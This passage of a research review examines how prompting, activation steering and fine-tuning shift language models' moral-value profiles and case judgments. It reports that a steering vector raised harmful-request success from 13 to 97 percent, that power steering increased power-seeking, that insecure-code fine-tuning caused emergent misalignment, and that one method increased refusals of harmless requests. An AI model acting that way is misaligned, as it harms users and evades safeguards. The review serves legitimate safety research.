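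One explanation is that prompting adds a general tendency to follow instructions. The differences between the prompted and built-in directions were similar across the ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. Adding the average of these differences to Llama 3.1 8B raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 13 to 97 percent on one set of requests. A prompt to value tradition may therefore raise a model's tradition score partly by making it more likely to follow instructions, without necessarily changing how it judges a case.

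Han and colleagues also tested steering on concrete cases. On dilemmas in which values conflict, GPT-4o-mini usually judged that the steered answer expressed the target value more than the unsteered answer did. In a text-based game, steering toward power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while steering toward benevolence reduced both. Value directions can therefore affect choices as well as ratings, but these results don't show that the choices match those of people who hold the values.

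### Profiles that change as a side effect

Fine-tuning can also change a model's profile unintentionally. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on narrow harmful data to misbehave on unrelated topics. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models on code with security flaws and matching versions on secure code.

Before training on insecure code, the models scored higher on care and fairness than on authority and purity. After training, the lower scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o rose until all their scores were high and nearly equal. Qwen3 changed in the same way but less, while Qwen3.5's scores still varied across foundations, with purity remaining low.

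The flattened models, which had been trained on insecure code, still scored high on care and fairness, while the original models' scores on both fell when they were told to play villains such as a gang enforcer or a cult lieutenant. Yet after the insecure-code training, GPT-4.1's average score for well-aligned answers to open-ended questions fell from 93 to 42 out of 100. A model can thus score high on care and fairness and still give harmful answers, so its questionnaire scores are a poor guide to its other behavior.

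The training also affected how the models played 100 ordinary characters. GPT-4o gave the highest or lowest possible rating in 19 percent of its answers before fine-tuning and 73 percent after training on insecure code. Training on secure code also raised the figure, to 48 percent, so part of the change came from fine-tuning itself. Repeated answers by the same character became less consistent after both kinds of training, but more so after training on insecure code.

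Costa and Vicente measured questionnaire scores and open-ended answers but not ratings of moral cases. Under the weighted-sum model, a language model with uniformly high scores should judge every kind of wrong harshly. Given the harmful answers, that prediction would need a direct test.

### Training on moral judgments

Researchers can also train a model directly on verdicts, without a profile. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) trained four models in two ways, using 251,334 human judgments of everyday actions, each labeled by foundation. Direct preference optimization (DPO) taught the models to prefer the human verdict over a wrong one. The team's own method, ReSO, adjusted the models' activations rather than their answers, so that actions people judged similarly, such as two serious harms, had similar internal representations.

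This study did measure case judgments. On actions held out from training, DPO quickly raised accuracy to between 69 and 78 percent but hardly changed how the models grouped actions internally. ReSO changed the internal grouping much more but improved verdicts only slightly in three models and hardly at all in the fourth. A model can therefore learn to give human verdicts without organizing moral concepts as people do, and changing how it organizes them doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

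The two methods also had opposite effects on safety. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, ReSO cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 26 to 15 percent, while DPO raised it to 38 percent. Part of ReSO's benefit may have come from general caution, because the Qwen3 models also refused more harmless requests. Training with shuffled human judgments reduced the success rate by about 2 percentage points, compared with 11 for the real judgments, so most of the improvement came from the content of the judgments.

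Li and colleagues trained each model toward a single standard, pooled from the judgments of a large group of online workers. Their results show that training on moral judgments can affect how a model judges new cases and how it performs on unrelated safety tests, but not whether researchers could train one model to judge like liberals and another like conservatives.

### Training on questionnaire answers

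A limited search found no study that fine-tunes a model to a measured group's foundation profile and then compares the model's judgments of new cases with the group's. Kirgis suggests fine-tuning open models as future work in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*.

The closest experiment uses Schwartz's values instead of moral foundations. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, fine-tuned three models on ratings of 594 short statements, such as one about being eager to set high standards. To weaken one value, they changed the ratings of its statements to 1, the lowest rating, and kept the model's usual ratings for the rest. They also trained a control version on the unchanged ratings.

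The team then tested the models on posts from r/AmITheAsshole, which did not appear in the training. GPT-4o had labeled each post with the main value at stake and the verdict that someone who cared little about it would give. For example, a person refuses to lend a friend a large sum after recently getting out of debt. Someone who cares little about security should be more likely to blame them. The score is

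gain = Σ_y w_y × (P_after(y) − P_control(y)),

where P is the probability of verdict y. The weight w is 1 for the verdict expected from someone who cares little about the value, −1 for the opposite verdict, and 0.5 for the third option. The table shows the average gain in percentage points.

| Value weakened | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
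| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Weighted average | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

Training on ratings alone changed verdicts on unfamiliar cases, but the changes were smaller than they appear, because moving 5 points of probability from one verdict to its opposite counts as a gain of 10. Llama's average gain of 10.6 is therefore equivalent to moving about 5 points. Qwen's average depends heavily on security and would be about 9.5 without it.

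The score can also rise when a model becomes more neutral. If neutral is the third option and gains 20 points, 10 from each of the other two verdicts, the score rises by 10 even though the model leans no further toward either side.

Fine-tuning failed most clearly on conformity. It lowered the models' conformity ratings, but their verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues found that statements about taking action carried over better than statements about restraint or deference. This could be a problem for the authority foundation, since much of it concerns deference.

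The same team tried activation steering, with directions computed from statements for and against each value. Average gains ranged from −0.8 to 1.2 points, so steering hardly changed the verdicts. DPO did no better, with average gains from −3.6 to 1.1 points. Stronger steering or a different layer might have worked, but these results are a reason not to assume that the questionnaire shifts Yu and colleagues found would extend to case judgments.

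Nie and colleagues weakened one value at a time to an extreme that few people hold, and compared the model's verdicts with GPT-4o's expectations rather than with the verdicts of people who have such values. *From Values to Opinions* (2023), which did compare its models with people, introduces a method for giving a model a target distribution of values. It reports that the resulting models predicted the opinions and behavior of people with similar values better than the baselines did. However, the values weren't moral foundations, and the predictions were about stances on issues and everyday behavior rather than how wrong particular acts are.

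Fine-tuning on a group's average answers would also leave out differences between individuals. Even a model that learned the full spread of answers to each item might answer the items independently, so that the same simulated person rates one loyalty item high and the next low. Such a model would reproduce every average without giving any simulated person a stable profile.

Training on individual people's answers would avoid this. A researcher could fine-tune a model on the MFQ answers and vignette ratings of some of the 443 Japanese respondents who completed both, then give it only the MFQ answers of the others and ask it to predict their ratings. As with prompted models, the benchmark would be an ordinary regression on the five foundation scores.
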